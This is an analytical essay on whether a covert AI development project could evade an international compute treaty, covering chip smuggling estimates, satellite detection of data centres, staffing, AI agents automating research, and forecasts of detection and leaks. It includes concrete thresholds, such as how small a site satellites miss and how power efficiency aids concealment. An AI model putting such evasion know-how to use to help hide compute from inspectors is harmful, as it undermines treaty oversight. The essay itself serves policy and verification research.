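Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Most of the changes the researchers tested cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by roughly the same factor at every scale, but for the transformer the factor grew with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a low performance target and 29 times less at a higher one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, gave a factor of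 352.

Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide their compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text, also mattered more in large runs. Together, it and the transformer account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

A group with little compute gains less from a new method and may not recognise a good one, because its advantage looks modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, which would help efforts to limit secret research by limiting chips.

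The scale they call "small", however, is very small. They suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, but one H100 does that much arithmetic in about half a minute. Eight H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under two months, and a run that size would benefit from nearly all the efficiency gains in the reconstruction. For this purpose, the chips in a back room today are as good as those a respectable laboratory had a few years ago.

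A method that improves with scale can also show promise in small experiments. The transformer's inventors noticed its advantage with hardware weaker than a single H100. Chinchilla scaling was harder to spot because it clearly outperforms the older recipe only in larger runs. The study that established it took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the equivalent of 14 months on eight H100s. A small secret group could therefore have found the transformer, the more valuable of the two innovations, but would have struggled to find Chinchilla scaling.

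*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If so, a group confined to a few chips might find different methods, as Barnett also expects. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they did not study changes after 2023 or the training that teaches models to reason at length.

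Scher takes the warning that many ideas fail when researchers scale them up from an interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google. Shazeer's view carries some weight because he co-wrote the transformer paper and is the sole author of another of Barnett's 36 innovations. A small group might therefore come up with a list of promising methods without knowing which would work in a frontier model.

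### What 8, 1,000 and 100,000 chips could find out

How far a group could narrow that list depends on its hardware. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At the 35 per cent utilisation that Unemployment Labs assumes for training, one chip does about 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year. The prices below cover only the chips and are based on the figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

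| H100s | Price | FLOP in a year | Time to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | Time for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $250,000 | 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 34 years | 1,100 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 weeks | 9 years |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 day | 33 days |

Barnett estimates that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is near the top of the range for frontier models in 2025. All the times would double if the group got only half the utilisation, which could easily happen if its staff were inexperienced or ran many short experiments.

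With eight chips, a group could repeat all the original transformer experiments in four hours. It could test a new design or a faster way of doing the same calculations, and train small models to see whether the advantage grew with size. But its largest run, using every chip for a year, would be about 1,100 times smaller than a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The group could not tell whether a trend continued up to that scale. It could only publish its idea, sell it or pass it to somebody with more hardware.

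A group with 1,000 H100s could run the experiments behind all 36 of Barnett's innovations in seven weeks, using about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The original research used more compute because some experiments failed, but even if the failures took nine times as much as the published experiments, the group would need only about 16 months. It could repeat a study like Chinchilla in less than four days, or train one model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and have most of the year left for research.

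Such a group could train a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model within a year only if it also made training nine times more efficient. The whole field has made training three times more efficient each year on average, so a gain of that size has taken it about two years. A secret group would probably take longer, even though it could read what others published.

With 100,000 chips, the group would have enough hardware to test its ideas properly. It could do a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's every day, or test a new method in about five weeks on a model as large as the leading ones of 2025. This still might not be enough to overtake the best companies, since the estimate in Mint was that going well beyond the present frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips.

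The 1,000-chip project is big enough to do most of the research that Barnett catalogued, but at 1.3 kilowatts per chip it would draw only 1.3 megawatts, far too little to stand out among the world's data centres. A treaty limit of 16 chips would make the project illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

### How many people it takes

Estimates of how many people matter to AI research are rough guesses, and they range from dozens to tens of millions, mainly because they count different things. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, gives the lowest figure. He says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. MIRI thinks the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. The larger figures count everyone with the skills to contribute, or everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI.

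The papers on Barnett's list show that a small group can produce a single advance. Eight people wrote the transformer paper. Two wrote the paper on RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a model within a stable range, and two wrote the paper on AdamW, a widely used training procedure. These researchers worked in a large open field, where they could consult colleagues and build on other people's results. A secret team would have to work without some of that help, and it would need many more engineers to turn its methods into a frontier model.

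MIRI says that losing the top 500 researchers would cut algorithmic progress to about a third of its present rate. If that is right, the remaining researchers would still reduce the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in a little over six years, instead of about two.

Scher expects a much larger effect from making the research a crime. He guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, because people and companies would fear punishment, the work would carry a stigma and investors would withdraw. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

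If progress were proportional to effort, a tenfold improvement would take about 20 years at 10 per cent of the present effort and about 200 years at 1 per cent. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since researchers duplicate a lot of one another's work and would presumably drop their least promising projects first.

The effect of restrictions also depends on who continues the research. If 5 per cent of the effort survived, scattered amateurs with no money for large tests might achieve very little with it, while a government programme with good researchers and thousands of chips could achieve more. Criminal law does little to deter people working for the state that would have to prosecute them, as the staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme were.

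### AI systems in place of experts

A government or company that cannot recruit enough researchers could use AI systems instead. If a model can choose experiments, write the code and interpret the results, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Scher points out that copies of an AI system are much harder to detect than human researchers, but inspectors who find them can monitor them closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

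Automated researchers need chips too, which leaves fewer for experiments. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them cannot hold the full weights of the largest open models, which take up about a terabyte. A group with eight chips would have to use a smaller or compressed model, and running it would leave little capacity to test its ideas.

Companies already use AI heavily in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. The agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at launching them (35 per cent). Some of the improvement since March may come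 from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff and 30 per cent of its compute. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a secret project with good agents could already manage with noticeably fewer staff.

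The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks, seeing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica also notes that the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis and falling to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

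Most of that help still went to people directing the work. Responding to the report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

In one research test, AI agents working without human help had ten hours and a single H100 GPU to turn base models, which have only been through pretraining, into models that follow instructions. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 51.1 per cent for the developers' own instruction-following versions. The test used agents such as GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and newer ones would probably do better.

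AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, in which money was not the main obstacle. Researchers gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and plenty of computing credit. The papers' original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had set up their own hardware and run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most interesting ideas after weak tests, kept pursuing poor ones and spent less than half the money. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made their reviews harsher.

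AI systems do better when the goal is narrow and easy to score. In the test on one H100, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small model to score 89 per cent at calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for the developer's version. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model with little instruction. That could help a secret group adapt a model it had obtained from someone else. Prime Intellect tested models on a similarly well-defined problem without internet access and found that they differed greatly in skill, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

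These results may already be out of date. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one researcher's idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. For now, a secret project would probably still need a few people with good judgement to decide which results to pursue, but it could hand much of the routine work to AI agents.

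If AI took over the judgement as well, a project's size would depend almost entirely on its chips. Economists disagree about how far better algorithms could make up for a lack of chips. A common model treats capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute used in training. On that assumption, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms would let 1,000 chips do the work of 100,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the findings of Gundlach and colleagues contradict this model, and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, automated researchers with 1,000 chips might develop excellent methods that they lacked the compute to use.

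METR found no clear sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR was not confident in this assessment, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also has far more chips than a covert group is likely to have, so its experience is weak evidence of how well automated research would work on a small hidden cluster.

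## What chip smuggling shows about hiding hardware

A project with 1,000 or 100,000 chips has to acquire and store them. The best evidence of how easily people can move AI hardware secretly comes from the smuggling of American-designed chips into China. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced chips there, and refused them by default. It tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits.

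### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI started its April 2026 estimate with twelve alleged cases of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains toward China. The cases come from indictments and investigative journalism, and range from one involving a college student with six chips to one involving servers worth $2.5 billion. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

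Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that computing power. In the first, American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting the $2.5 billion of servers through a company that was sending them on to China. The second concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, so Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them.

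To get from these cases to a total, Epoch AI had to estimate how much smuggling went unnoticed. A simplified version of its calculation takes the middle of the range for each of the two big cases, which cuts the 282,000 to about 191,000. Subtracting 20 per cent, Epoch AI's central allowance for false or exaggerated reports, leaves 153,000. If those are a quarter of all the smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. If they are 80 per cent, the total is about 190,000, and if they are 10 per cent, about 1.5 million. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

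Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its median estimate of 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which found that about a quarter of tax evasion cases and a third of corporate fraud cases are detected.

Epoch AI made a second estimate, starting with dealers in China. It multiplied the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, though both draw on some of the same press reports.

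Combining the two gives the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's total.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI adapted much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips with three times the computing power of the previous year's, since about half were newer models such as Blackwells.

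C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched official documents for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, together worth $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $31,000 for an H100, that sum would buy about 430 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its method is therefore a poor way to measure the scale of smuggling, though it can prove that smuggling happens.

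### How the smuggling came to light

Smugglers had to find customers, which made them visible. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that more than 70 distributors were offering them online. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The stocks claimed in them implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those claims unreliable. The builders of a secret AI project would have no reason to advertise, so journalists would find them much harder to trace.

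The largest schemes also left discrepancies in the accounts. Megaspeed had bought far more processors than Nvidia could find. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that the company receiving the servers had nowhere to store or use so many. Other investigators traced payments. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes the case of Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty, along with its founder, to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. More than $50 million had come from China by wire transfer.

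A large order did not always lead to exposure. One broker sold 2,400 chips to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to Epoch AI, the sale was big enough that Nvidia staff visited to make sure the costly equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all of the chips as smuggled.

Investigators often learned about smuggled chips after the chips had gone. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Such late detection is enough for a prosecution but may come too late to stop a dangerous AI system. Governments may also know more than they reveal. In the Supermicro case, American officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public.

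### A weak agency and a strong opponent

The smugglers' success partly reflects the limited resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the export rules. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the bureau's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. That budget had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on controls against Russia and new rules on chips.

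The rules were unclear for a time. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a regulation that had required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it did not say whether such sales still needed one. It took a year to confirm that they did, and it let companies keep using the chips they had bought in the meantime. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that wants stricter controls, treats this as evidence that American firms had illegally sold an unknown number of chips.

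China's government had no reason to help enforce American law, and part of it may have been helping the smugglers. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, a November 2026 New York Times report by Buckley and Barnes, describes a secret campaign, at least two years old, by the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. The minister, Chen Yixin, reportedly set up a team that answers directly to him. Its work is said to include collecting intelligence on the chip industry and helping Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them into the country.

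This account comes from current and former officials of governments in Asia, Europe and the United States, who spoke anonymously. Chen has publicly called for a "struggle against blockades" on technology, which is consistent with their account but does not confirm the smuggling. China has rejected related allegations of espionage as "pure fabrication".

If the officials are right, a state intelligence service helped with some of the recorded smuggling. A government that planned to cheat on an AI agreement could use the same service, and it would also control the territory where the chips ended up.

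### Smuggled chips are not a secret project

Once the chips reached China, their owners could install them in an ordinary data centre, connect it to the grid and hire staff. They might not want American officials to find out, but no American inspector could ask to see the building. Under an international agreement, inspectors would have access to declared sites and could follow up suspicions about others. Epoch AI's guess that three-quarters of smuggling goes undetected therefore doesn't show how many chips would escape such inspectors, which is the subject of MIRI's guess about hidden chips.

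Buyers often gave mundane purposes for the chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists four Nvidia A100s that a state institute bought for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two restricted data-centre chips and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal. These descriptions may be incomplete, since C4ADS says most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. But a frontier training run would need far more chips than either institution sought.

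Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them in another country. American rules have generally allowed this, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate. Mozur and Satariano report in *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions* that Megaspeed's largest customer was the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Alibaba also helped to found Zhejiang Lab, which has strong links to China's military. The reporters could not establish whether the lab had used any of Megaspeed's chips, and Alibaba denies providing services to the military. Tracing chips to a customer does not show what the customer did with them. In November 2026 the Trump administration said it would go ahead with a rule requiring overseas data centres to get a licence.

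A company can break an export rule without keeping its AI project secret. The Chinese companies in Will DePue's study may have concealed their Blackwell chips, but they published their models. A secret project would also need enough chips working together to train something dangerous.

The known smuggled chips were scattered among many buyers. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents were at one site, that site would have more computing power than all but four of the data centres Epoch AI tracks.

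### What satellites can find

Analysts outside government can now measure the largest AI data centres without going inside. They start with news reports, company announcements and planning documents, then look for the site in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electricity substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Permits for diesel generators often state how much power each can supply.

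Analysts can estimate how much electricity the computers use from the cooling equipment, since nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its size and the number and diameter of its fans, multiplies by the number of units and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. After estimating a site's power, Epoch works out how many chips it could run, using records of the chips the owner has been buying.

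The method can go wrong. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 data centres with a combined computing load of up to 15.1 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The table compares the three largest sites with two in Inner Mongolia, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column shows each site's power divided by its computing capacity.

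| Site | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.9 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |

The two Chinese sites appear to use Huawei chips, which need more than twice as much power as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. A project with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s would need about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency, but about 210 megawatts at Horinger's. Smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore make a Chinese project more capable and, by reducing its power use, harder to detect.

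Satellite images can also expose false claims about publicly known sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found inconsistencies. It also warns that small data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities, where they lack the features analysts look for.

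Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will eventually use at least 100 megawatts, and says smaller ones are harder to find. That cut-off could miss the 85-megawatt project. A more thorough search could find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A project with 1,000 H100s would be far below that limit.

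Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Known companies hold much of the rest, at sites that Epoch AI has not catalogued. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had earlier traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that owned them, but only 15 per cent of the total to particular sites. They think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so hidden data centres could exist, though this does not prove that any do.

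The 46 per cent also cannot be used to estimate how many secret sites a search would find, because most of the companies in the database publicise their data centres or at least apply for permits. Analysts have sometimes found data centres with less information, but the companies involved were not trying to hide them from satellites. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and saw that the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

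Finding a site may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is "possibly" the user at Ulanqab. American AI companies also rent computing power under contracts that often keep the arrangements for a particular site secret. A forbidden training run could therefore happen in a data centre whose location, size and power supply are public.

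## Forecasts of how far a secret AI project could get

To estimate how soon a secret AI project could produce something dangerous, forecasters need to know more than how many chips a government could hide. They also have to assume how fast a small project would progress and how long it would escape notice. A supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, combines these assumptions. It treats China as the side that cheats, though similar calculations would apply to the United States.

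### From hidden chips to a date

The AI Futures Project assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that American officials do their job well. It still estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving those officials unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that somebody finds the project later.

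In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. Astral Codex Ten describes a slightly worse case, in which governments find 98.5 per cent of chips and China hides the other 1.5 per cent, or 3 million. These conversions are rough because the total would have grown by the time the deal took effect.

For the storyline in which China cheats, the forecasters chose a smaller project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, built under a hydroelectric dam. The AI Futures Project says that about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so the secret project has half of one per cent as many. At 35 per cent utilisation, it could still do a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, near the top of the range for 2025, in about a week. At the efficiency of the Colossus 2 data centre in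 Memphis, it would need about 425 megawatts, though newer chips should need less.

The next step turns the shortage of chips into a delay. The group's best guess is that research with a tenth of the compute goes six times slower. If the same rule holds for larger gaps, a project with *R* times less compute than a leading company would be slower by a factor of

6<sup>log<sub>10</sub> *R*</sup>.

Setting *R* at 200, to match the half of one per cent, would exaggerate the delay, because rival companies split the other 100 million chips and repeat much of one another's work. A member of the scenario's team, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, instead compares the secret project with a single leading company, which had about 30 times as much compute before the deal. By the formula, the secret project would then need 14 years to do what the company could have done in one.

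This simplified sum helps to explain a result that baffled one reader of the scenario. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before superintelligence would have arrived in an open race, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. The length of the delay depends heavily on the guess of six. The group's 80 per cent interval for that number is 3.5 to 8, which would put the delay between about 6 and 22 years. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now, so better measurements of progress at today's companies would narrow the forecast.

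Another reader objected that a secret project might not have to follow the same path as the companies. If one H100 does roughly as much computation as a human brain, which is a contested estimate, 1.5 million of them could run many fast copies of a design that learns as efficiently as people do. The team member replied that it is rare for a sudden leap in design to work with far less compute than the frontier, and that people have long tried to build brainlike AI without success. That is a good reason to think such a leap is unlikely in any given year, but the chance of one grows over a decade or more.

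The team member estimates that the project has around a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected, allowing for both its slow progress and the risk of detection.

| Input or result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute in early 2029 | 200 million H100-equivalents | Forecast; analysts can estimate today's total from chip sales |
| Share that China could divert | 0.1–1.4% | Judgement; smuggling offers a partial comparison |
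| Gap with a leading company | About 30-fold | Calculation from forecasts of hidden and legal chips |
| Slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute | 6-fold (3.5–8) | Model that relies on uncertain estimates of software progress |
| Work left when the deal starts | About a year at full speed | Forecast |
| Chance of matching top experts undetected before 2040 | About 10% | Result of the model, including judgements about detection |

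### Why MIRI's estimate is lower

MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The scenario's secret project is at the upper end of that range. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would progress about 21 times more slowly than one with 500,000.

Much of the difference between the two groups' estimates comes from the date. MIRI has today's chips in mind, while the scenario's deal comes several years later, when there are many more chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a ninth of the scenario's total for 2029. MIRI's range would be 0.05 to 2.3 per cent of the 2025 stock, which overlaps almost entirely with the AI Futures Project's range. If a cheat can hide a fixed share of the world's chips, it can hide nine times as many by waiting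 until 2029, even if inspectors are no worse at their job.

The groups also count different things. MIRI includes any chip that slips through, such as gaming cards modified for AI, and these might belong to many unconnected owners. The AI Futures Project estimates what one government could gather for a single purpose. MIRI gives no confidence level and says that nobody knows the true number. The AI Futures Project gives an 80 per cent interval, but this also depends heavily on judgement because nobody has ever run a search like the one the project describes.

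A commenter on the scenario pointed out that the hidden stock of chips could shrink for human reasons as well as through wear. Leaders and staff change, and a newcomer may object to the project or leak it. Some owners will be tempted to sell their chips to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies will have more time to collect evidence. A long delay is therefore less dangerous than it appears in a model that assumes a fixed hidden stock, unless the cheat can find replacements.

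### How yearly chances of detection add up

A slow project has to stay hidden for longer. If overseers have a probability *d* of finding it each year, and the years are independent, the probability that they find it within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A 20 per cent chance of detection each year adds up to 67 per cent after five years and 89 per cent after ten. Over the 14 years in the calculation above it reaches 96 per cent, but over six years only 74 per cent. Limits on chips therefore help inspectors even when they do not reveal anything, because they give inspectors more years to detect a project.

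The 20 per cent is only an example. As a very rough historical comparison, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's nuclear programme, Natanz and Fordow stayed hidden for an average of about nine years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of detection of about 11 per cent. At that rate, overseers would have a 70 per cent chance of finding a project within ten years. But the average leaves out any programme that nobody has found, and much of the monitoring was far weaker than a treaty on AI would require.

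If the chance of detection were 20 per cent a year, a ten-year project would have an 11 per cent chance of finishing undetected. That is close to the scenario team's 10 per cent, but partly by coincidence. The scenario's project would probably still be short of its goal in 2040 even if nobody found it, so the team's figure could hold with a lower yearly chance of detection.

The weakest assumption is that the chance of finding a project each year is independent of earlier failures to find it. The analysts who misread images of Tarmiya, Iraq's enrichment site, would probably have misread the same images a year later. Suppose half of all secret projects are of a kind that inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of finding each year, and the other half are of a kind they can never recognise. The average chance in the first year is still 20 per cent. After ten years, however, the chance of having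 found a given project is only 50 per cent, rather than the 89 per cent that independence would give, because nearly all the projects still hidden are of the second kind.

Detection could also become more likely with time. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040, lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data will make governments very confident that no secret project exists. One of its forecasters thinks there is about a two-thirds chance of reliable lie detectors if the world pauses AI development at the level of top human experts. Without such inventions, the group is less sure but still thinks somebody would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. A government that discovers the project must also stop it before it succeeds, and the formula leaves out the time this takes.

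### How long people keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled leaks by insiders in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which he wrote mainly to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a year, his formula for the probability that it comes out within *t* years is

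1 − e<sup>−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>)</sup>.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a rate 60 times higher.

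The estimated chance that a secret AI project would be exposed depends heavily on which rate is used. If 1,000 people know about the project for ten years, the chance is 4 per cent at the lowest rate and 89 per cent at the highest.

For the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed secret for 18 years, the model's estimate depends heavily on whether junior staff who guessed the truth count as sharing the secret. If all of the roughly 65,000 staff count, even the lowest exposure rate gives only a 1.5 per cent chance of keeping the secret that long. But only 30 of the 4,200 people at the programme's Vector institute had clearance to know the purpose of the work. If that share held across the programme, about 460 people knew, and the chance of keeping the secret rises to 97 per cent.

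Critics object to Grimes's data for similar reasons. He counted the whole staff of the surveillance agency, about 30,000 people, although many of them cannot have known about the programme. He also took his leak rates only from secrets that got out, which makes secrets in general look harder to keep than they are. His formula also limits the average to one leak a year, however many people share the secret, so even a billion conspirators would have a 5 per cent chance of keeping quiet for three years. In the original version of the formula, the cumulative chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has been exposed stays exposed.

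In the model, the chance of a leak from a small group is roughly proportional to the number of people who know. If AI systems let a government run a project with 100 people instead of 1,000, the risk from insiders would fall to about a tenth, whatever the true value of *p*, but the project's chips and electricity use would be no easier to hide.

### Leaked algorithms and late deals

Under Plan A, legal projects publish their research methods, so a secret project can read them and does not have to invent everything itself. How much this helps the secret project depends on how far regulators can slow work on algorithms.

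Better methods currently cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If that rate continued and the secret project could use every improvement, a project with one-thirtieth of the chips a leading company had before the deal could match what that company could do then in about three years. It would take about six years if regulators halved the pace of improvement, and about nine if they cut it to a third. These estimates hold only if better algorithms can fully replace chips. If many improvements work well only in very large training runs, as the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the project would catch up more slowly.

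A commenter also asked what would stop the cheat from developing methods that the legal projects had agreed to avoid. The compute model includes nothing that would stop it, and the cheat might progress faster than the model predicts if it uses methods that others have rejected as unsafe.

The project could also speed up its work by stealing the legal AI systems' weights, training its own model on their answers or using them as researchers. The scenario team thinks using them as researchers would be very hard to do undetected, because inspectors would monitor what the systems were working on. Theft is a bigger uncertainty. In the story, governments soon become confident that they can protect the weights, and they resume training in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the exact date doesn't matter much, but the plan depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing on whether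 theft is possible.

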